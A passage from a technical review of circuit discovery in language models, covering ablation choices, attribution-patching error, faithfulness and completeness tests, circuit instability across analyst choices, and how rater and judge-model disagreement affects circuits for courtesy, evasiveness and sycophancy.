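The choice of ablation can even reverse which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made same-size alternatives to published circuits by swapping some of their parts. They then compared pairs of alternatives by faithfulness and by how often each gave the model's answer on new prompts. For a task where GPT-2 completes a range of years, they instead counted any year after the start year as correct. On that task, the more faithful circuit was correct less often in 4.4% of pairs with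 resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, its accuracy was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

The comparison favours resample ablation because the researchers also used it to measure performance on new prompts. The high figure for zero ablation therefore partly reflects disagreement between the two kinds of ablation. But even with resample ablation throughout, the more faithful circuit performed worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs among circuits found by EAP-IG and three other search methods. Geng and colleagues also selected 100 persistent reversals and found that restoring some of the full model's normal signals corrected 96 of them. This suggests that the replacement values caused much of the problem.

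The effects of ablations can also cancel out. Suppose one component outside the circuit adds 30 points of courtesy and another subtracts 30. Ablating both leaves the rating unchanged, so a circuit that omits both looks perfectly faithful, although the model's courtesy normally depends on both. A search over tens of thousands of edges has many chances to find such combinations, especially if it selects edges to maximise the faithfulness score.

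Pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour that makes no sense. In small transformers with mostly zero weights, about 30 nodes are enough to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly takes about 10 nodes. Without the smaller pronoun circuit for comparison, the nonsense circuit would look like a real finding.

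*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which introduced this approach to sparse models, says its circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. In the paper's early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to achieve but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave more complete ones.

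Replacing random subsets of the outside components, instead of all of them at once, partly remedies cancellation. In the courtesy example, some subsets would contain only one of the two opposing components, and replacing those subsets would move the rating by 30 points.

### Components that the search misses

A faithfulness test applies to the circuit that the search returned, so it may not reveal that a better candidate was available. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how the fast gradient estimate goes wrong. If a is a component's value, δ the change that patching makes to it and M the metric, the true effect is approximately

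$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here H contains the metric's second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it assumes the metric changes linearly. Most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, so you can't predict it by examining the patched component alone.

Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2's indirect object task, exact patching ranked one head that detects repeated names 7th, but the estimate ranked it 27th. Adding the second term moved the head up to 12th.

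A second term that is large relative to the first is also a warning sign. In Pythia 410M, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Averaging the slope over several points, the idea behind EAP-IG, often reduces the error. A version that treats each head separately reduced it from 18% to 3% for indirect objects in GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% for factual recall in Pythia.

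These corrections need a differentiable metric, and a judge's rating of finished text isn't differentiable. A researcher who relies on ratings can instead apply exact patching to a shortlist of components, including those that fell just below the cutoff. Zhang and Wang note that better estimates alone don't establish completeness.

### Comparing a circuit with the model and with chance

A circuit can also be treated as a statistical hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's scores to be unrelated to the original model's. The minimality test requires that removing any edge of the circuit matter more than removing an edge from a randomly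 added path.

They tested six circuits. The two that Tracr had compiled from programs behaved as expected. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect objects and year ranges failed all three tests.

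These tests need only a score, so they would also work with courtesy ratings. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is no clear discrepancy in the data, and noisy ratings make discrepancies harder to detect. An inaccurate judge or a small set of prompts would therefore make a circuit more likely to pass. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, say 5 points, and to require enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

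Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The indirect object circuit had failed every strict test, but it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

Removing a circuit can be equally uninformative. Removing the circuits for indirect objects and year ranges did more damage than removing the whole model when their values were replaced with those from a corrupted prompt, but not with zero ablation. Similarly, the 9,776-edge sycophancy circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced from instructions to output had a faithfulness of only 16.9% but a necessity of 101.1%. A behaviour may depend on much of the model, in which case breaking it by damaging one part is easier than finding a part that produces it alone.

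### Completeness and backup components

The strict completeness test covers every subset of the circuit's parts, but most later work only removes the entire circuit once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes its check as keeping only the circuit's complement (everything outside the circuit) and looking for near-zero accuracy. This is the same intervention as removing the entire circuit, so passing both checks doesn't provide two pieces of evidence.

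This check can miss a backup. Suppose a detector responds to an instruction to be courteous and sends a signal to a main writer, which produces the polite phrases. A backup writer also receives the signal but acts only when the main writer is inactive. A search returns a circuit containing only the detector and the main writer.

| Parts removed | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Courteous | Courteous |
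| Detector and main writer | Curt | Curt |
| Main writer only | Courteous, through the backup | Curt |

The first row is the faithfulness test and the second is the weak completeness test. The circuit passes both because the backup also depends on the detector, so removing the whole circuit disables the backup too. Only the last row shows that the circuit is missing something. The weak test catches a backup with its own source of information, because that backup keeps working after the circuit is removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for models in which two different circuits are both faithful.

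The direction of patching affects which parts of a circuit a search can find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes connections as logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough, so corrupting one in a clean run has no effect, and a search that works this way misses one or both. Restoring either input in a corrupted run does have an effect, so a search that restores inputs finds both. The reverse holds for an AND gate, where both inputs are necessary.

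Their method combines the two searches. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing similarly sized circuits found by the usual search, and faithfulness was about the same. However, they measured completeness by removing the entire circuit, so they didn't show that the combined circuits pass the strict test. The method may also miss backups like the one in the courtesy example. That backup is inactive in the clean run, and copying that inactive state into a corrupted run changes nothing.

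Finding such backups requires disabling the main components and then checking which other components have become important. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used "conditional co-ablation" to recover backup components for the indirect object task, but its circuits at that stage had only 10 to 14 nodes and were far from fully faithful.

The strict test can't be run in full, because a circuit of 3,000 edges has 2³⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Researchers could instead group the edges into 20 blocks by layer or apparent function, remove each block in turn from both the circuit and the model, and rate the replies. With 64 prompts, that means rating 2,560 replies. They should also try removing combinations of blocks chosen to make the circuit and the model behave differently, because random subsets made the indirect object circuit look much more complete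 than a deliberate search did.

### Checks for behaviours that need a rater

A circuit for tone or evasiveness could look convincing for several uninteresting reasons. Researchers can test for many of them separately.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Matched random circuits | Any set of this many edges would do |
| A second metric, not used in the search | The circuit fits only the metric that selected it |
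| Blind human ratings of text written with only the circuit intact | The judge model is responding to something people don't regard as the property |
| Partial interventions | The effect appears only when a strong intervention disrupts the model |
| Fluency and length | The rating changed because the text broke down or became shorter |
| New phrasings | The circuit works only for the wording used to find it |
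| Models with a planted version of the behaviour | The method would miss the mechanism or invent one |

A random circuit should match the real one in more than size. If the real circuit forms connected paths from the source to the output and the random one doesn't, the comparison is too easy to pass. For the circuit that carries sycophancy steering, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a connected random circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.15%, compared with 91.6% for the real one.

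Even so, many mediocre circuits will pass. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a program to prune GPT-2 small and tested it on new tasks. For simple syllogisms, the program found a circuit of 1,175 edges with 82.6% faithfulness. This circuit contained all five known components, and removing it eliminated the behaviour. Random circuits of equal size had zero faithfulness. Yet after a little more training, the program found a circuit of 290 edges with 92.0% faithfulness. The software library *CircuitKIT* adds a comparison with circuits chosen by the size of the model's weights. For courtesy, the most useful comparison would probably be a circuit that the same method found for something else, such as humour or reply length.

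A second metric is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu added judge ratings to their stored-answer scores. These ratings would expose a circuit that merely makes a few stored sentences more likely, but they wouldn't reveal a bias towards long replies if both metrics shared it.

Human raters should read replies from the full model, the circuit alone and the corrupted run in random order, without knowing which is which. Frank's blind labelling of refusals in Phi-4-mini used a similar method, but the replies came from a model with a few heads missing, not from a circuit running alone, and refusal is much easier to recognise than tone. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu list the lack of human ratings as a limitation of their sycophancy study.

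Partial interventions move the circuit's values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the corrupted run to the clean one. If courtesy rises only when the values reach those of the clean run, or only beyond the normal range, the intervention may be forcing the model into an unusual state. The steering vectors of Shih, Winnicki and Darve would have failed this check because they stopped working at natural size.

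We shouldn't always expect a steady rise. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the indirect object circuit a few at a time, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, probably because some heads lower the model's preference for the correct answer. Refusal may also turn on or off abruptly. A fairer comparison is with the model's own response to graded instructions, such as requests to be slightly, fairly or very courteous.

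Raters should score fluency separately from the property, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did by having their judge rate coherence with a separate prompt. They also compared replies from the same 48-token window, which controls for length but doesn't show how a longer reply would develop. Requiring equal length can also overcorrect, because courtesy often takes more words. Comparing ratings among replies of similar length would avoid treating those words as an error.

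Researchers can test whether a circuit stays faithful under new phrasings by finding it with one instruction, such as "be courteous", and testing it with another, such as "answer like a hotel receptionist". A low score on the new prompts could mean that the circuit doesn't transfer, or that those prompts are hard for any circuit. To distinguish the two, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares the circuit's faithfulness on the new type of prompt with that of a circuit found directly on that type. In that study, changing only the sample of test prompts moved the score by a median of 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller shortfall is weak evidence that the circuit doesn't transfer. A circuit that fails on new wording may still be correct for the old wording, because models can use different circuits for different phrasings.

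Planting a behaviour in a model is the closest substitute for a reference circuit. Researchers would have to control which components produce the behaviour, because ordinary training doesn't reveal which ones learned it. For flattery, they could perhaps adapt the method behind InterpBench so that only a few chosen heads affect it. None of the studies of tone, evasiveness or sycophancy discussed so far includes such a model.

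The planted circuit should also be used to test the scoring. Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models and found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than the true circuit but matched the model's answers less often. In one model, with zero ablation, this happened in 71.7% of comparisons, and the altered circuits' match rate was 61 percentage points lower on average. A search that maximised that score could reject the planted mechanism even after finding it. A method that succeeds on planted flattery may also fail on natural flattery, which could involve many more components than anyone would plant.

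## How far circuits change with the analyst's choices

To find a circuit, researchers have to choose a search method, a way of corrupting the prompts, a metric, a cutoff and a sample of prompts, and usually several options are defensible. A handful of recent studies, all using tasks with a right answer, repeated the search under different choices to see how much the circuit changed.

Most papers that measure this change compare circuits by overlap, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%.

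### One task analysed thousands of ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, which should be about as favourable a case as the field has. It combined seven kinds of choice: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the cutoff, the wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the cutoff in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

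The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts would give the same account. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Circuits with quite different edges can produce the same claim.

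The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits, and the maximum possible with nine claims is 88.9%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to a distributed set of components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse set in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. By the sizes Mahale reports, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs, which limits their overlap to 4%. The contradiction between early and late layers also largely tracks size. Of the circuits that the program classed as distributed, 84% pointed to early layers, while 74% of the sparse ones pointed to late layers. Some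 of the small circuits may be the last part of a larger one.

Mahale checked for this by dropping size from the claim and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges.

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All circuits, full claim | 73.2% |
| Circuits selected with the same metric, full claim | 59.4% |
| All circuits, layers only | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, layers only | 27.1% |
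| Random circuits of equal size, layers only | 38.2% |

At equal size, the circuits are more consistent than random ones, but more than a quarter of pairs still differ on the layers. That average somewhat understates the disagreement because it includes the circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges. At those sizes every circuit produced the same claim, but so did every random circuit, so the agreement is uninformative. At each of the smaller sizes, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed on the full claim.

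Standardising one choice didn't solve the problem. The metric mattered most, and fixing any other choice lowered the 73.2% by about 3 points or less. The random sample of prompts made a difference of only 0.1 points to the claims. These figures depend on which circuits survived the cutoff, since one of the four metrics supplied 52% of those circuits. They also come from one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on a second model but had not yet run it.

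### Changing the prompts

The sample of prompts matters more if we look at the edges themselves. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They first measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the edge's mean effect. With EAP, the fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean, so approximation adds a lot of noise to the variation already present between prompts.

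They then repeated the EAP-IG search on different data, in three models and on up to three tasks. When they redrew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, the average overlap between circuits was 56%. It was 79% with new prompts from the same kind of source and 80% with paraphrased prompts. Redrawing may give less stable circuits because it leaves out over a third of the original prompts each time, so each search uses less varied data.

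Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 redrawn datasets. The overlap for their own circuits, averaged over all models and tasks, is well below 80%.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task about completing a range of years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with only 3 edges in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the indirect object task, the overlap fell as low as 7%. But those circuits had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least about 70% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that match the model well.

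Some of the noise is avoidable. By giving every slope the same weight, EAP-IG treats an edge's value as if it moved evenly from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, when it may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each slope by the change that occurs in that step:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\cdot\left(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\right)$$

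Here x⁰ to x^K are evenly spaced points between the corrupted and clean prompts, a_e is the edge's value at each point, and M is the metric. The resulting circuits generally overlapped across different samples of prompts at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and were about as faithful.

Circuits can also change when a prompt is reworded, which is harder to deal with. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when they patched it in another. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

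This may be compatible with the 80% overlap under paraphrasing, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, and they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb task.

The extreme faithfulness scores on some individual prompts are less worrying, because Wu and colleagues attribute them mainly to small differences between the clean and corrupted scores rather than to missing edges.

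A circuit may still work on other prompts even if it overlaps little with the circuits found for them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names, or in the active or passive voice. A circuit transferred if it was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

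In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 93% on that task, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth item. Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for those that transferred one way, and 45% for those that didn't transfer.

The same study shows that a search can hide such differences. The researchers mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 92% on addition and 70% on the box questions, although the circuit for addition alone scored −17% on the box questions. Together, the circuits found for each task separately contained 98% of its edges. This suggests that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, which could also happen if a set of sycophantic replies mixes agreement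 with praise.

A possible remedy is to group prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This separated different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than a random split.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples, and did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs and once with single MLP neurons. These are the results with EAP-IG when each example's circuit contains the top 10% of parts:

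| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent between examples, but ablating another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, these circuits had 17 components in common across all six tasks, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but had little in common from one example to the next.

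Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the usual estimate with a different signal passed back through the network. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLPs found by relevance patching and EAP-IG overlapped by only 23% on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

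These circuits are sets of components, and two tasks could use the same components through different edges. Still, a supposed courtesy circuit made mostly of MLPs might be no more specific to courtesy than to addition, even if it stays stable across prompts.

### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that two working circuits for the same behaviour can share very few edges. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for indirect object identification circuits and penalised the search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1%. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Across 20 searches with this penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

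But those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Circuits can therefore overlap very little and still share a small core that achieves most of their accuracy on its own. Even so, the core isn't necessary. The researchers reduced it to three edges with 86.7% accuracy, then searched separately on prompts with each order of names. Both searches found accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges.

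The researchers argue that the model normally uses several such mechanisms at once. I am less sure, because a search that rewards accuracy can assemble a circuit the model doesn't normally rely on, much as pruning found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Removing either of the two circuits did reduce accuracy to about 46%, but zeroing over a thousand edges might do that even if the model doesn't normally rely on the circuit.

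*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a more reassuring explanation of low overlap, which is that it can come mostly from noise in the search. In its main task, the model must copy the word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The study varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each in five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from repeated searches within the same band overlapped by only 39% on average, and using different bands lowered this by just two percentage points, to 37%.

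The circuits also worked on one another's data. Edges selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

A test like this is convincing only if it can detect different mechanisms when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts. In the test, edges specific to one gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect at least a large difference.

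Mahale concludes that the unstable circuits in GPT-2 small are not versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. In the copying study, by contrast, pairs agreed on 78 to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model.

This is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it looks. Mahale's least accurate circuits got 51% of prompts right, barely better than guessing between two names, and two sets of random guesses will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanisms produced them. The most accurate group got 95% right and agreed on 92% of prompts, but its kappa was still below 0.05, so the few errors mostly fell on different prompts. Different mechanisms could explain this, but GPT-2's errors on this task tend to be by small margins,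 and different ablations may simply change the answer on different close prompts.

The higher agreement in the copying study isn't strong evidence for a shared mechanism either. Circuits in the four larger models averaged 88 to 96% accuracy. If two circuits with an accuracy p make unrelated errors, they agree on a share of examples equal to

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This gives 79% for p = 0.88 and 92% for p = 0.96, about the range the researchers observed. So the evidence for one mechanism comes from the transfer tests, not from this agreement.

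Both studies can be right, because they varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method and metric fixed in its main comparison, and nearly all its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that could hardly do the task. Some of those circuits may be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, while others differ because the ablation or corrupted prompts changed what the circuit had to explain.

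Researchers could take only the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection, match them for size, and test whether edges found with one method improve circuits found with another. They could also compare how strongly each circuit favours the right name on each prompt, since a right-or-wrong score discards most of that information.

Even if those circuits proved interchangeable, the same wouldn't hold for every change of prompt. Varying word frequency is a mild change, and the failures between variants of a task suggest that larger changes can involve different mechanisms.

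### What carries over to tone or sycophancy

Everyone agrees that "Mary" is the right answer in the indirect object task, so none of this instability comes from ambiguous labels. A study of courtesy requires the same choices of method, ablation, cutoff and prompts, and there is no obvious reason they would matter less. The analyst must also choose a rubric, rater and contrast.

These additional choices could make circuits much less stable, but they might not. In Mahale's study, the metric had a large effect on the claims, while the prompt wording had a small one. Two courtesy rubrics might rank replies almost identically and lead to nearly the same circuit, but two contrasts, such as one based on an instruction to be polite and one based on a rude customer, could lead to very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that instability may look different in open-ended text, which they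 didn't study.

An analyst can measure how much each choice changes the circuit by running the search under every combination of choices. Three rubrics, three judge models and three contrasts give 27 combinations, and repeating each search on five samples of prompts makes 135 searches. The repeats show how much circuits of a given size vary when only the sample changes. If they overlap by 55% on average, and circuits from different rubrics overlap by 52%, the rubric adds little variation. If circuits from different contrasts overlap by only 10%, the next step is to test whether each one still works under the other contrast, because low overlap alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ.

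## What disagreement between raters does to the conclusions

Comparing three judge models is worthwhile because judges disagree, and so do people. The effect on a circuit depends on why they disagree. Random mistakes mainly make the results less precise, which more data can offset. But if some raters consistently mean one thing by "evasive" and others mean another, more data won't help, and the circuit found from their pooled labels may not match what either group meant.

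### How much people disagree about evasion

The best figures for evasiveness come from political interviews. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,445 questions put to four American presidents, together with the answers, in a dataset now known as CLARITY. Raters label each answer as a clear reply, a clear non-reply (such as openly declining to answer) or an ambivalent reply. These three levels divide into nine types, and the ambivalent types include implicit answers and deflections. If someone asks whether you have seen their chocolates, saying that the children were in the room this morning is an implicit answer, while saying that people shouldn't leave chocolates around the house is a deflection.

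Three raters, trained on expert-labelled examples, labelled the same 317 answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.644 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine types. They agreed almost perfectly when separating clear replies from clear non-replies (0.97), but less when one of the two levels was "ambivalent" (0.65 and 0.71). Similarly, raters in Frank's study of censorship agreed perfectly on refusals but only moderately on evasion.

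*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applied the same categories to 3,574 answers by Romanian presidents. Agreement was much higher, at 0.843 for the levels and 0.678 for the types. However, the three raters were all women aged 22 to 24 with undergraduate training in psychology, and they met an expert three times to resolve disagreements and discuss borderline cases. The answers may also have been easier to classify. *PolERo* left out questions with several parts, and 55% of its answers were clear replies, whereas about 60% of the American answers were ambivalent.

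Even these raters agreed poorly on deflection (0.364). In one example, a journalist asks whether forests are a matter of national security, and the president replies that they are a matter of national spirit. The official label is "deflection", but a listener could reasonably take the answer as a polite no.

Judge models disagree as well. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label replies from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, as safe or unsafe. Pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies about drugs and weapons. If each model made random, independent mistakes at a rate e, two models would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so e would be roughly 5 to 11%. The real error rates could be higher, because two models that make the same mistake don't disagree.

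### Mistakes and different readings

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Researchers use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects defensible differences in interpretation, not only mistakes.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters misunderstand the task, the instructions are ambiguous, or the raters have different values. They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in each of 350 conversations. For each person, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the person's labels.

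Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Experts labelled such deflections safe, but the instructions didn't settle whether they were. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer instructions might remove that difference, but whoever wrote them would have to decide which group was right.

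Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical way to separate mistakes from different readings. They write the label Y that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here μ is the reading that raters share and δ is this rater's stable departure from it. The other terms describe how reliably raters express what they think: β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general tendencies, such as missing sarcasm, and σ is momentary noise, such as tiredness. If δ is negligible, the raters are all trying to measure the same thing, but if it is large, there may be no single right label.

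Estimating these terms requires unusually rich data. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation in acceptance was 1.08 between judges and 0.97 between items. It was 0.48 for particular combinations of judge and labeller, so some raters consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict.

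The researchers conclude that different readings explain the disagreement on this task better than errors around a single truth do. I think the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because items varied almost as much as judges, there were only four judges, and a strict judge may read the sentences the same way as a lenient one. The result for particular combinations is more relevant, but as they acknowledge, two raters could also agree because they use the same poor shortcut.

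Other evidence confirms that these four people had stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of them had written a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. But the explanations also reveal writing style, so this doesn't prove that the raters applied different standards.

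Unclear instructions are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and three human coders, the researchers themselves. Recent models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the people. When the team clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models. Researchers looking for an evasiveness circuit could likewise clarify their labelling instructions and check agreement on a small sample of replies before starting the search.

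### How reliable judge models are

The results of Nakamura and colleagues are encouraging for studies that use judge models, but they come from a yes-or-no question, which is relatively easy. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, had Grok-4-Fast sort the CLARITY answers. It scored 0.80 out of 1 on the three levels and 0.51 on the nine types. It recognised only 19% of the answers that raters had labelled as dodging, which means ignoring the question altogether. It also mistook 42% of implicit answers for explicit ones. Some of the apparent errors were on answers that the raters had disagreed about.

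Grok's result wasn't unusually bad. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) reports on the competition that produced this result, where the best entries scored 0.89 for the levels and 0.68 for the types. The scoring was generous, since it accepted any rater's label as correct. A judge model might therefore be good enough to measure whether an answer is ambivalent, but a circuit for dodging in particular would depend on much less accurate ratings.

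Judge models also often disagree with experts about long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. Qwen3-Max agreed with the experts 67% of the time on average when it had reference answers, and 58% without them. For pairs of creative texts, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same text as the experts 51% of the time and Qwen3-32B up to 64%. A rubric didn't help most of the models on this task. These figures don't apply directly to Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study, because their judge rated sycophancy in replies of at most 48 tokens, but they suggest that a judge may be unreliable for tracing tone through an essay.

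A judge may also agree with some groups of people more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human raters on content moderation. In profiles built from three of its datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the pattern varied between models. Agreement with an average of all raters could hide such differences.

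A judge can also contradict itself when the format of the question changes. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed Gemma 3 12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

To find out why, they traced circuits inside five judge models. Their metric was the expected rating, which is the sum of the ratings from 1 to 5, each multiplied by the probability the model gives it. Unlike the single rating a model outputs, the expected rating has a gradient, so they could use a version of edge attribution patching that also follows connections between positions in the text. They traced one circuit for the rating and another for a yes-or-no (or similar) answer about the same items.

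The rating and classification circuits shared components in the middle and later layers, which Feldhus and colleagues call the latent evaluator. Separate components near the end turned the judgment into a number or a word. In Gemma, on a task about whether sentences are grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were shared, 9 served only the rating and 5 only the classification. So the model seems to compute one graded judgment and then pass it through different output pathways, which don't always give matching results.

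In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Three of the four exceptions involved restaurant-style reviews or preferences between replies, the more subjective tasks. It's also less certain that the shared components are specific to judging. Disabling them in Qwen2.5 7B lowered its accuracy on one set of medical questions from 78% to 48%. Disabling random components lowered it more, to about 20%, but a loss of 30 points is still large.

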